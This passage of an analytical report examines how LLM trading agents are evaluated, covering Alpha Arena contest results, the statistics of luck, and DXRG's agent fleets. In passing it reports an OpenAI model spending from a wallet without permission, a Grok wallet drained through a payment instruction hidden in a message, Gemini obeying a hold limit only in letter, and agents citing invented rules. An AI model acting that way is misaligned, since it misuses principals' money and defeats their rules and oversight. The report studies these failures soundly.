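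Outsiders may also learn that an AI was involved only because its operator disclosed it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model used a wallet without permission to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The tokens had little real value. Without OpenAI's own disclosure, an outsider would have seen only a routine test payment.

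A limit agreed in advance would make the operator's explanation of some losses less important. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes registering an agent's spending cap or permitted recipients and checking each payment against them. With a registered cap of $500, Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have been a breach whether it was a mistake or a stunt. The same test would have applied to the loss of about $150,000 from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after an attacker hid a payment instruction in a coded message. Freysa's failure is the easiest of the three to judge because its public rule worked in much the same way.

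## Real-money trading contests and the problem of luck

The organiser of a trading contest gives each model the same amount of money and the same instructions, then publishes what happened. Outsiders therefore know which model is supposed to control each account and what task it had, which they could rarely learn from the wallets of AI agent projects. They still have to trust the organiser about which model was used, and Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software had started the trades in Alpha Arena, the best-known of these contests.

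After 17 days, Alpha Arena's best model was up 22% and its worst was down 63%. Luck alone could easily have produced that gap, so the contest's record of how the models traded is better evidence than its ranking.

### Six accounts with $10,000 each

The research company Nof1 ran season 1 of its trading contest from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The contestants were two Chinese models (DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4). Each had $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange whose public records let outsiders confirm each trade.

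The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. A perpetual future is a bet on a price with no expiry date. The trader puts up a deposit and in effect borrows the rest, which is called leverage. At 20 times leverage, the contest's maximum, a $1,000 deposit controls a $20,000 position, so a 5% move against the trader would wipe out the deposit. The exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position before that happens.

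Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how software sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes. The prompt included no news or history of the model's earlier decisions. The model could bet on a rise (go long), bet on a fall (go short), hold or close a position. To open one, it had to give the amount, the leverage, a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the prices at which it would take its profit or cut its loss.

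On 19 October, for example, Claude's account was worth $10,259. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, and planned to sell at $111,000 or cut its loss at $106,361. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software queried Claude 443 times, and it kept to the plan every time. Just before the sale, bitcoin was up only 2.6%, but the position had gained $1,756, or 17% of the account's value at the start of the trade. By then Claude had also bet on two other coins. The three positions were all bets that prices would rise, and together they were worth 7.4 times the account.

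Press reports disagree about how the season ended.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos' gains and losses | Balance in the founder's post, from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The first set, from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, is more likely to be right. It matches the percentages in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that the organisers put GPT-5's loss above 62%. The second set comes from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* noted that the contest's website showed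 worse results. Azhang may have posted while some models still had open positions. An advantage of holding the contest on Hyperliquid is that anyone who knows the accounts' addresses could settle the question from its records.

### How the models traded

The models behaved differently despite having the same instructions. In the season and the trial runs before it, Nof1 saw Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini go short far more often than the others, while Claude hardly ever did. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence seemed unrelated to results.

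The season's fees fit Nof1's observation about size. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades, according to Protos. Qwen paid $1,654 on 43 trades, by Sina's count. Qwen therefore paid about $38 a trade and Gemini under $6, so Qwen's average trade was probably about seven times as large.

Each of the six models made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades. At a 30% win rate, a trader breaks even before fees only if the average win is 2.3 times the average loss. Qwen's profit must therefore have come from about a dozen winning trades, some of them large.

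Nof1's prompt shaped some of this behaviour. In early tests the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions and to tie their size to the model's confidence. Sina points out that the contest can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of these instructions.

### Later seasons

Season 1.5 ran from late November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked American technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes four parallel competitions, in which each model had a separate $10,000, or $320,000 in all. One competition provided news and a memory, another stressed protecting capital, a third showed the models their rivals' results, and the last required high leverage on every trade. Each model thus had four accounts,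 but no two ran under the same conditions.

Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value, according to Sina. The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12.11% across the four competitions and 34.59% in the one that showed rivals' results, where it made 158 trades. Qwen made 43 trades in all of season 1, but 1,418 in a single run with the same prompt as Grok.

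Sina reports that outsiders can check season 1's trades on the blockchain. For season 1.5, held on the platform trade.xyz, it mentions only Nof1's public archive of prompts, reasoning and orders. Such an archive contains more detail about each decision than a ledger does, but the operator controls what goes into it. Season 2, in which Nof1 plans to test its own model, had not started by late November 2026.

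### What 17 days can show

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the returns vary. Suppose an account's daily excess returns average m and have a standard deviation of s. Crypto markets never close, so the annualised ratio is √365 × m/s. After n days, the standard error of the average return is s/√n. Ignoring the much smaller error in s, the standard error of the annualised Sharpe ratio is therefore about

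√365 × (s/√n) / s = √(365/n) = 1/√(years observed).

Over 17 days, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is 4.6. A result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be distinguishable from it at the usual 95% level, so a model would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 9. Investors would be very pleased with a ratio of 1 or 2 sustained over several years. An agent whose true ratio was 1 would have to trade for almost four years before its average result reached the 95% threshold.

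The only way to estimate the average return more precisely is to trade for longer. Recording the balance every minute would give a better estimate of how much the returns vary, but the average return would still depend on the first and last balances.

The formula agrees with benchmark results in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which tested language-model agents on past American share prices. With about a year of data per run, the formula gives a 95% interval 3.9 units wide, the same as the median width Wang found by resampling the returns.

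Luck is even harder to rule out when the trader being judged was picked for winning a contest. If six traders had no skill and traded independently, the luckiest would on average show a Sharpe ratio of about 5.9 after 17 days. Accounting for this selection, the winner would need a ratio of about 12, rather than about 9, to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Claude's account, with positions worth 7.4 times its balance, would have moved about 8% on a day when its coins moved 1.1%. An account that typically moves 8% a day will typically end up about 33% away from its starting value after 17 days (8% × √17), even if its trades are random. Qwen's 22% gain is unremarkable by this standard. DeepSeek's account stood at $22,031 after nine days, a gain of 120%, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek would have won if the contest had ended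 then, but its account lost more than half its value by the end. In a post that ForkLog quoted, Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end".

While the contest was running, Bitcoin Magazine suggested that the results might be indistinguishable from a random walk. Nof1 also warned that early successes might be luck, and it had seen the ranking change between trial runs.

Protos' headline that language models "can't trade crypto" has the same weakness, since the six accounts' combined 28% loss came from one market over two weeks. Other evidence makes the pessimistic view more convincing. Sina cites Flat Circle, a tracker of 11 real-money contests where the median model had made money in only two. Wang found no significant alpha (return beyond what the agents' market and style exposures explain) in any of 91 runs. Average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

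### Many trades on the same days

Counting Gemini's 238 trades instead of the 17 daily returns does not give 238 independent pieces of evidence, because trades on the same day depend on the same market. When bitcoin falls sharply, other cryptocurrencies usually fall too, and every model betting on a rise loses at once.

DX Research Group, the laboratory behind DX Terminal Pro, later ran a fleet of agents on Hyperliquid perpetuals, mostly with paper money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that treating every position in that fleet as independent made the confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so intervals 2.5 times wider correspond to a sample about six times smaller. The fleet's 6,400 closed positions would then contain about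 as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

It takes very little correlation to do this. If m positions open each day and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of the average return is larger than it would be with independent positions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

The 6,400 positions covered 47 days, or about 136 a day. If positions on the same day have a correlation of 0.04, the variance is 6.4 times as large as it would be for independent positions, and the confidence interval is 2.5 times as wide. Adding more models to the contest would not remove this limit, because each new account trades in the same market on the same days.

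### Entering the same agent twice

Contest organizers can measure luck directly by entering identical agents and seeing how far apart they finish. Researchers call this a null arm, because any difference must be noise. When Barton and colleagues ran identical prompt templates against each other, the results differed by about $3,500, so they now treat any smaller difference between templates as noise.

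Alpha Arena had no duplicates in season 1. The two systems are too different to apply the $3,500 figure directly, but it illustrates how much chance can affect results. DeepSeek finished $3,570 ahead of Claude, the only gap between neighbours in the season 1 ranking that was larger than $3,500.

Even the minute at which an agent trades can matter. Barton and colleagues ran identical trading set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart. In each of three pairs, one set-up made money and the other lost it: −$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75.

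Language models also add randomness. Wang ran six models through three periods of market history. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Those agents traded without leverage, so two copies of a leveraged Alpha Arena account would probably have finished much further apart.

Wang also compared each agent with random stock picks. A program replaced the stock in every purchase or sale with a random one from the same industry sector, kept the date and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill at choosing stocks should rank at the 50th percentile of these random results on average, and Wang's agents averaged the 54th. This comparison removes much of the luck of trading in a good or bad year, because the random trades take place in the same market as the agent's.

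Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile, where chance would put four or five. Six were below the 5th, so the results were more spread out in both directions than chance predicts. Anyone who published only the top seven would seem to have found skilled agents.

### Repeated looks and selective reports

People watching a live leaderboard are tempted to check the results constantly and announce a winner when the gap looks large. A standard significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If someone checks ten times as the data come in and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to roughly 19%. Barton and colleagues watched one of their p-values go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back to 0.0277, so the result was significant at the 5% level on the first and last of these readings but not on the second.

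Researchers can also try many definitions of success. Barton and colleagues tested 35 overlapping versions of one effect, and one was significantly above zero, about what chance would produce. They also retracted two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one. In both cases, the apparent advantage came from the dates when the group traded.

An operator with many wallets can show only the best one, even on a public ledger. Contest organisers can largely prevent this by naming the accounts before the first trade. They still choose the prompts, assets and dates, often after private trials, and they can choose when a season ends unless they have fixed the end in advance.

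### Trading in public

An open contest lets outsiders react to it as well as check it. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, argued that a strategy works best when nobody else has it. In remarks reported by blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*, he added that shared AI strategies could become self-fulfilling if enough people traded on them.

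Suppose thousands of people copy an agent's trades as soon as they appear. Their purchases raise the price after the agent has bought, and their sales lower it only after the agent has sold, so part of the agent's profit comes from its followers. If other traders can predict its next trade, they can front-run it, and the agent does worse.

*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the second danger for algorithms that trade on behalf of a group of investors. Such an algorithm could set a slippage tolerance, a limit on how bad a price it will accept, but an arbitrageur who can predict its purchases can threaten to push the price past that limit every time, so that no trade goes through. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the algorithm does better by accepting a worse price and losing part of its profit to the arbitrageur. Keeping the strategy secret avoids this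 problem, but an insider who knows the strategy can then exploit the investors in the same way.

The researchers also simulated an algorithm that correctly predicted prices on Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange, using data from June 2024 to July 2025. Even moderate defences against arbitrage cost it a significant part of its profit.

Yu and colleagues take this work to mean that any agent with a public wallet is vulnerable to front-running. That slightly overstates the result, which requires an adversary who can predict the next trade. A list of past trades may not be enough for that, but Alpha Arena's website also displayed the prompts, which included the prices at which each model planned to sell. Anyone could have sent those prompts to the same commercial models, although Nof1 kept one part of the instructions private.

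Even so, a copy of the model would not always have chosen the same trade. Barton and colleagues gave models the same scenario three times and did not let them stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the scenarios, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. An adversary might still profit from knowing which trades were likely.

Publicity probably had little effect on prices in season 1. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin when its prompt listed 25,459 bitcoin of open contracts on Hyperliquid, so its order was hardly worth attacking. Attacks are a greater danger when an agent has more money or the token is thinly traded.

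Outsiders could also bet on the contest. Struct lists a market for bets on which model would finish season 1.5 with the highest balance. It had 199 traders and a volume of about $31,000. Someone with a large enough bet would have a reason to trade against the leader, though these sums were probably too small to make that profitable.

Secrecy affects which agents researchers can study. Fábrega and colleagues listed seven AI-run investment projects, all of which kept their decision rules private. Allen and colleagues expect this to continue because disclosure costs money. Operators with profitable strategies have the most to lose by revealing them, so openly documented agents may well be worse traders than hidden ones.

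### Measures that need less data

A model's forecasting skill is easier to judge from its forecasts than from its trading profits. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an earlier test in which six models traded real money on prediction markets for 57 days. They lost 16% to 30.8% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. Returns that depend so heavily on the market are poor evidence of how well a model predicts events.

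Foresight Arena, a continuing contest, asks agents only for probabilities. Agents publish a hash of their forecasts on the Polygon blockchain before a deadline and disclose the forecasts afterwards, so anyone can check the record. An agent's score is the market's squared error minus its own. If the market's probability for an event is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the agent scores 0.12. An agent can't raise its expected score by betting more.

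Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that it takes about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many. A busy agent could make that many forecasts in far less than four years, though forecasts about related events would add less information. Anyone can register, so an operator could enter under many addresses and advertise the best one, although the researchers say that nobody can report these records selectively.

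Measuring a trader's choices takes even less data because they don't depend on what prices do afterwards. Suppose Claude had gone short in only 3 of the 38 trades that Protos counted. A trader who decided by coin flip would go short that rarely in about one of every 30 million sets of 38 trades. Claude's trades would therefore show very clearly that it preferred to bet on rising prices, though they would reveal almost nothing about whether it could make money. The preference might be a response to that fortnight's market, so Claude should be compared with other models that received the same prices. Barton and colleagues find that they can detect such preferences with a day's data, whereas results based on profit take weeks.

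Position sizes also show how much risk an agent is taking before anyone knows whether its trades will make money, and an evaluator who knows the agent's account can read them from the ledger without seeing a prompt. Claude's exposure, for example, was 7.4 times its balance. Position sizes also showed that the later DX fleet used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets.

A fairly small number of runs can also show whether a model follows a rule. Wang compared runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with and without an instruction to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share in stocks was lower with the instruction in all six pairs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect, the chance of a lower share in all six pairs would be 1 in 64. The same kind of agent showed no measurable ability to choose stocks in any of its year-long runs.

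Claude's bitcoin trade is another example. It was a single bet, so its result could be luck and is weak evidence of skill. But the model had 443 chances to abandon its plan during the trade and never did. The ledger shows only the purchase and the sale, so counting those chances requires the operator's logs.

A count of broken rules can miss evasion. In one of Nof1's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to hold no more than three times in a row. After the third hold, it issued an action that set a new trading plan, then went back to holding. This obeyed the rule as written, so a program checking for four consecutive holds would have found no violation.

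Even precise measurements of behaviour may also apply only to the conditions in which researchers made them. In its early prompts, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and stated the order, but several models misread it and got the market's direction wrong. Reversing the list fixed the error. Qwen went from 43 trades to 1,418 when both the market and the instructions changed, and the contest's design gives no way to separate the effects of the two changes.

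## A 3,505-agent deployment traced from instruction to settlement

In DX Terminal Pro, DX Research Group (DXRG) gave one model, Qwen3-235B, the instructions of thousands of users, whereas Nof1's Alpha Arena gave six models the same instructions. The DXRG event ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026 and involved 3,505 agents.

DXRG's logs of the agents' prompts and answers helped it find and correct several errors before launch, but most vaults still lost money. Outsiders can check the trades on the ledger, but most of the evidence about reliability comes from logs that only DXRG can read. DXRG concluded that an agent's reliability depends on its operating layer (the prompts, settings, checks and code around the model), but this claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

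### The market and its limits

The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that have no business behind them and whose prices depend on attention. In a press release before the launch, DXRG (2026) announced that from day 7 it would regularly eliminate, or "reap", the token with the lowest market value until one was left. Each reap used the ETH in the losing token's pool to buy the leading token, and holders of the losing token received compensation. The 2.3% fee on each swap consisted of a 2.0% protocol fee and 0.3% for the pool's liquidity providers.

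Owners could not place trades themselves, but they could change their settings, pause the agent, withdraw unspent ETH, or close the vault. In a second release, on 27 February, DXRG (2026) counted more than 1,500 participants and $6.1 million in deposits. The final figure of 3,505 counts vaults, which were limited to one per wallet. There may have been fewer owners than vaults, since one person can hold several wallets.

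The sliders and written strategies only changed the prompt, so the model could misread or ignore them. The prompt ranked high-priority strategies above the sliders. If a user chose the smallest trade size but wrote a high-priority strategy to spend half the ETH on one token immediately, the agent was supposed to spend half.

Hard limits outside the model constrained each trade. Each vault had a cap of between 5% and 100% on the share of its ETH that one trade could use, and a slippage tolerance of between 0.1% and 50%. Purchases of a newly launched token were initially limited to 0.01 ETH, and that limit rose by 0.01 ETH every five minutes until it was removed after 50 minutes. At the loosest settings, an agent could still put all its ETH into a single established memecoin, so the limits did not always prevent unwise trades.

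The private log linked each prompt to the answer, the checks and any transaction, so DXRG could distinguish causes that look identical on the ledger. If an agent doesn't sell a token at its user's target price, the model may have misread the strategy, the user may have written a second strategy that contradicts it, or the software may have rejected the sale because of slippage. DXRG had promised "all decisions logged onchain", but decisions that led to no transaction were recorded only in the private log.

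### Errors found before launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. Between revisions, it ran test markets with about 2,000 agents and replayed 3,000 recorded scenarios, changing the prompt while holding the market, portfolio and settings fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 4,900 samples of the agents' stated reasoning to measure how common each error was. The replays are the best causal evidence in the study, because a change in the market cannot explain a difference between two prompts on the same scenario.

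In 57% of decisions to sell, agents cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The rate fell to 3% after Barton and colleagues removed law-like wording from the prompt, described the agent's earlier decisions as context instead of precedent, and forbade invented thresholds and named rules. Some of this improvement may be superficial, because the new prompt banned the kind of phrase used to label these errors, and an agent could have kept selling for the same bad reason without naming a rule.

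DXRG judged that agents also gave fees too much weight. In one version of the prompt, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned fees. In the next version it was in the first paragraph, and 74% did. That version also added guidance on how often to stay out of the market, so the comparison is less clean than Barton and colleagues suggest, but the guidance is unlikely to have produced such a large jump. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to observe. That share fell below 10% after DXRG moved the fee next to a note that these tokens typically moved 10% to 50% a day.

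The new guidance caused another error. It set a minimum share of calls in which agents at each activity level should observe, and the model treated these minimums as targets. As a result, agents at the highest activity level traded on 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. Some agents also began to trade at regular intervals, citing the number of calls since their last trade as a reason to trade again.

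The reaps also confused agents. In one test, the price of the DOGPANTS token crashed as its elimination approached, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours even though holders were due compensation. DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the payout before the crash. In the affected test group, the share of ETH that agents had invested then rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

DXRG treated more investment as an improvement, and it probably was for users who had asked for active trading. But most vaults in the live event lost money, and an agent that stayed out because of the fees would have kept its user's ETH, so the "fee paralysis" that DXRG corrected may have been the more profitable behaviour. The tests show that the changes made agents follow the intended design more closely, which is what this report means by reliability, but they don't show that users were better off.

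### The live run

DXRG then froze the model, the prompt template and the checks for 21 days, so that users' choices and the market were the main things that varied. The published excerpt of the final-day prompt raises a small doubt about the freeze, because it contains the sentence "The tournament is in its final stage", which would have been false on day one. But the template could insert text conditionally, and the condensed excerpt may leave out the condition for that sentence.

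The sliders worked in the intended direction. Agents at the lowest activity level traded on 2.8% of calls, and those at the highest on 16.8%. Agents with the smallest trade size setting spent about 2% of their available ETH at a time, and those with the largest about 95%. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between users could have contributed, but the results agree with the controlled tests.

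The invented rules persisted after launch. In September, Barton and colleagues reported them in 13.3% of live trades early on and 6.1% three weeks later. The rules appeared in 41% to 54% of decisions to observe, which leave no trace on the ledger, and that rate showed no lasting improvement. The pre-launch figure of 3% covered only decisions to sell, so it is not directly comparable, but on its own it would suggest that DXRG had nearly solved the problem. If the prompt really was frozen, the fall among trades needs another explanation. Users may have rewritten their strategies, or the agents most prone to the error may have stopped trading.

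Of the trades that passed the software's checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. This rate excludes proposals that the checks rejected. If agents proposed 1,000 trades, the checks rejected 200, and 799 of the other 800 settled, the settlement rate would be 99.9% even though a fifth of the proposals failed. Barton and colleagues counted rejected proposals separately but did not publish the number. A settled trade can also be the opposite of what the user wanted. The settlement rate is therefore good evidence that the execution code worked, but it provides almost none about the model.

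### Thousands of agents, one token

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. In the busiest minute, agents bought it 441 times. If the software spread its calls evenly, at 12 to 15 an hour for each agent, it called about 690 to 860 agents in that minute, and more than half of them bought FEET. On average, only 4% of calls led to any trade.

The agents did not communicate, but they all read the same market data. Each purchase raised the price and trading volume shown in later prompts, so FEET looked more attractive to the next agent while costing that agent's user more. Human traders also chase rising tokens. The shared model and prompt probably strengthened the effect, but Barton and colleagues did not separate these causes. They could have done so by replaying the hour with several models, or without the volume figures.

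Some of the other evidence for herding is weaker. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. With about 300,000 trades in 12 tokens over 21 days, each token averaged about eight trades every ten minutes, and more as the reaps removed others. A popular token could have met the threshold regularly without any agent reacting to another. The largest cascade is more convincing, with 438 sales of POOPCOIN a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

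Portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two vaults (the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held) rose from 0.304 to 0.473. But agents had fewer tokens to choose from by the end, so the overlap would have tended to rise even if they had picked at random.

Barton and colleagues also argue that agents with the same model can still behave differently, because 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents traded the same token in the opposite direction. That figure is close to what we would expect by chance. If buys and sells were equally common and arrived at random, about 87% of trades would share a five-minute period with an opposite one, and uneven timing would push the figure higher. Agents with different slider settings clearly traded at different rates, which is better evidence for their argument.

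### Who made money

Only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit, and the median "true return" was 0.492×, according to Barton and colleagues. If that means the final value divided by the deposit, the typical vault lost about half its money. Yet users deposited 4,984 ETH in total and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Neither paper defines "true return" or reconciles these figures.

There are at least three ways they could:

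- **Large vaults lost less.** If nine users deposit 1 ETH each and get back 0.49, while a tenth deposits 91 ETH and gets back 87.6, the median return is 0.49× but the group withdraws 92% of its money.
- **The return covers only the ETH that agents spent.** A vault that received 1 ETH, traded with 0.16 and lost half of that would have a return of 0.5× on the money it traded, and its owner could still withdraw 0.92 ETH. The April paper defined a profitable vault by comparing its value with the amount "deployed", which makes this explanation plausible.
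- **Some money went in and out without being traded.** DXRG told users that they could withdraw at any time. Each unused deposit that came straight back would raise the share withdrawn without changing anyone's trading result.

All three may be true at once. The deposits, withdrawals and trades are public, so an outsider could check by calculating each vault's result. The total does show that the fleet as a whole did not lose half of the ETH users deposited. Only agents could trade in these pools, so apart from fees and whatever remained in the pools, most of what one vault lost went to other vaults.

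Barton and colleagues found that 41% of the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat made a profit, the highest rate of any active group. In the April paper, users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform. The September paper compares them with "the median" instead. If that meant the overall rate of 16.2%, 68% of the users who gave specific instructions would have been profitable and 41% could not have been the highest rate, so the April version is more likely to be right. Neither result shows that clear instructions cause profits, since people who write precise rules may also know more about trading.

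### The successor fleet on Hyperliquid

DXRG's second fleet, on Hyperliquid, had the same five sliders and a similar prompt. From 8 June to 15 August 2026, its agents traded about 100 perpetual futures. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time. Nearly all the active ones ran Qwen3.7-Plus. Most started with $10,000 of simulated money. Six users also traded with real money, in positions worth between $14 and $2,000.

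The agents did not adjust their leverage to the risk of each market. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved in the previous 24 hours, and the median leverage was five times in every group. At that leverage, a typical hourly price move would change the value of the deposit behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group, where the typical move was 0.31%, and by almost 9% in the most volatile, where it was 1.75%. Forced liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median result fell from a 0.1% loss to a loss of nearly 1%.

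This may be obedience more than bad judgement. When users named a leverage in their written strategies, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. An agent told to use five times leverage is reliable if it does so in every market, even if the instruction is dangerous. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum, though these agents held only about 11% of the positions. Agents with the same kind of strategy but a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

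The choice of which assets to display in the prompt had a large effect on what agents traded. Each prompt listed nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in listed assets, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Big movers might attract traders anyway, so a better test is to compare the third-biggest gainer, which appeared in the prompt, with the fourth, which did not. The two had usually risen by similar amounts, yet agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the general decline in interest down the ranking, Barton and colleagues estimated that being displayed made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen.

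The paper calls this its one clean causal result. It is a natural experiment, so it depends on estimating how much interest would have fallen between third and fourth place anyway. Randomly changing the length of the list would be a stronger test. The effect on profits was small or uncertain, with estimates of the cost ranging from nothing to $17,000.

The fleet lost $217,000 in seven weeks, mostly in simulated money, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Real trading would probably have gone worse, because the simulation left out slippage and the regular payments between holders of perpetual futures, and it let losing positions run about twice as far before liquidating them.

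Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with ordinary Hyperliquid traders over four days in August. The agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, compared with 50% of 16,009 for the human traders. This gap is uncertain because, with DXRG's 2.5-fold correction for trades on the same days, the range for the agents is roughly 28% to 54%, which includes the human traders' 50%. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a few bad days for the market would have hurt them more. Over a week, the gap was much larger, with only 15% of agents ahead compared with 53% of human accounts, but that is still a single week. The agents' long run of losses is better evidence that they traded badly than the comparison with ordinary traders.

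### What an outsider can check

DXRG maintains a public dashboard of DX Terminal Pro's trades. Outsiders cannot independently check most of the successor study because its paper trades are not recorded on any blockchain.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Can an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rules cut from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell | Pre-launch prompt comparison | No |
| Fee-led inaction cut from 32.5% to below 10% | Pre-launch prompt comparison | No |
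| Invented rules in 6% to 13% of live trades | Observation | No |
| 99.9% of submitted trades settled | Observation | Partly, because failed transactions are on the chain but rejected proposals are not |
| Activity slider raised trading sixfold | Observation | Approximately, from public settings and trades and the known schedule of calls |
| 1,544 vaults bought FEET within an hour | Observation | Yes |
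| 92% of deposited ETH withdrawn | Observation | Yes |
| 16.2% of vaults in profit, median return 0.492× | Observation | The data are public, but the definition of return is missing |
| Leverage ignored volatility in the second fleet | Observation | No, except for any real-money trades whose addresses are known |
| Displayed assets 1.75 times as likely to be chosen | Natural experiment | No |
| Second fleet won less often than retail traders | Observation | Only the retail traders' side |

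The controlled results are all private, so outsiders can recompute only the observational ones. They can confirm that the agents herded but cannot test DXRG's explanation for the agents' mistakes. Even the public results depend on DXRG's word that Qwen chose the trades.

DXRG builds operating layers, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. It did publish its fleets' losses and retract three of its own findings, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but verifying its results would still require access to the logs.

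### Does reliability belong to the operating layer?

Barton and colleagues write that reliability is "an operating-layer property, not a model-only property". This is almost certainly true if read literally, because a model can't trade without checks or a prompt. Their definition of the operating layer even includes the call to the model. The September paper makes the stronger claim that the system around the model affects behaviour more than anything the model decides.

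DX Terminal Pro cannot establish the stronger version. The pre-launch tests changed the prompt but kept the model the same, so they cannot show whether changing the model would have helped more. DXRG had also chosen Qwen by comparing several models' answers to 250 trading scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge. Choosing among models that had passed such a screen would matter less than choosing among all models.

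One of DXRG's own tests did change both the model and the operating layer. In it, Claude models had to construct a valid swap on an Ethereum exchange. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time. Adding DXRG's checks and prompts to Claude 4.6 raised the rate to 99.9%. Which change contributed more depends on the measure. The newer model lowered the failure rate by nine percentage points and the operating layer lowered it by about four, but the model cut failures to about a third of their previous level and the operating layer cut them to a fortieth. The test covered only whether the transaction was valid, which ordinary code is good at checking.

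In another test, Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 scenarios from the second fleet and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the models had to choose a trade, however, their choices ranked no better than random ones, so the result is weak evidence that the model hardly matters. If no model can predict the next few hours of prices, a test of profitable choices can't show which model is better at anything else. The models did differ greatly in how often they repeated a choice, as the previous section described, and consistency is part of reliability.

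User instructions also mattered more than the claim implies. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest setting of the activity slider traded on 1.51% of calls, or 3.95% if their users' written strategies included insistent instructions to trade. That is 2.6 times the rate, though Barton and colleagues present the result as evidence that the slider still constrained trading. In the second fleet, written strategies often overrode the frequency slider altogether.

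The operating layer can cause failures too. During one 48-hour period in the second fleet, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective order that should have closed them at a set loss. This supports a practical version of DXRG's argument, because no model could have fixed the error by reasoning better. DXRG also calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, but even its best exit rule would not have made the fleet profitable.

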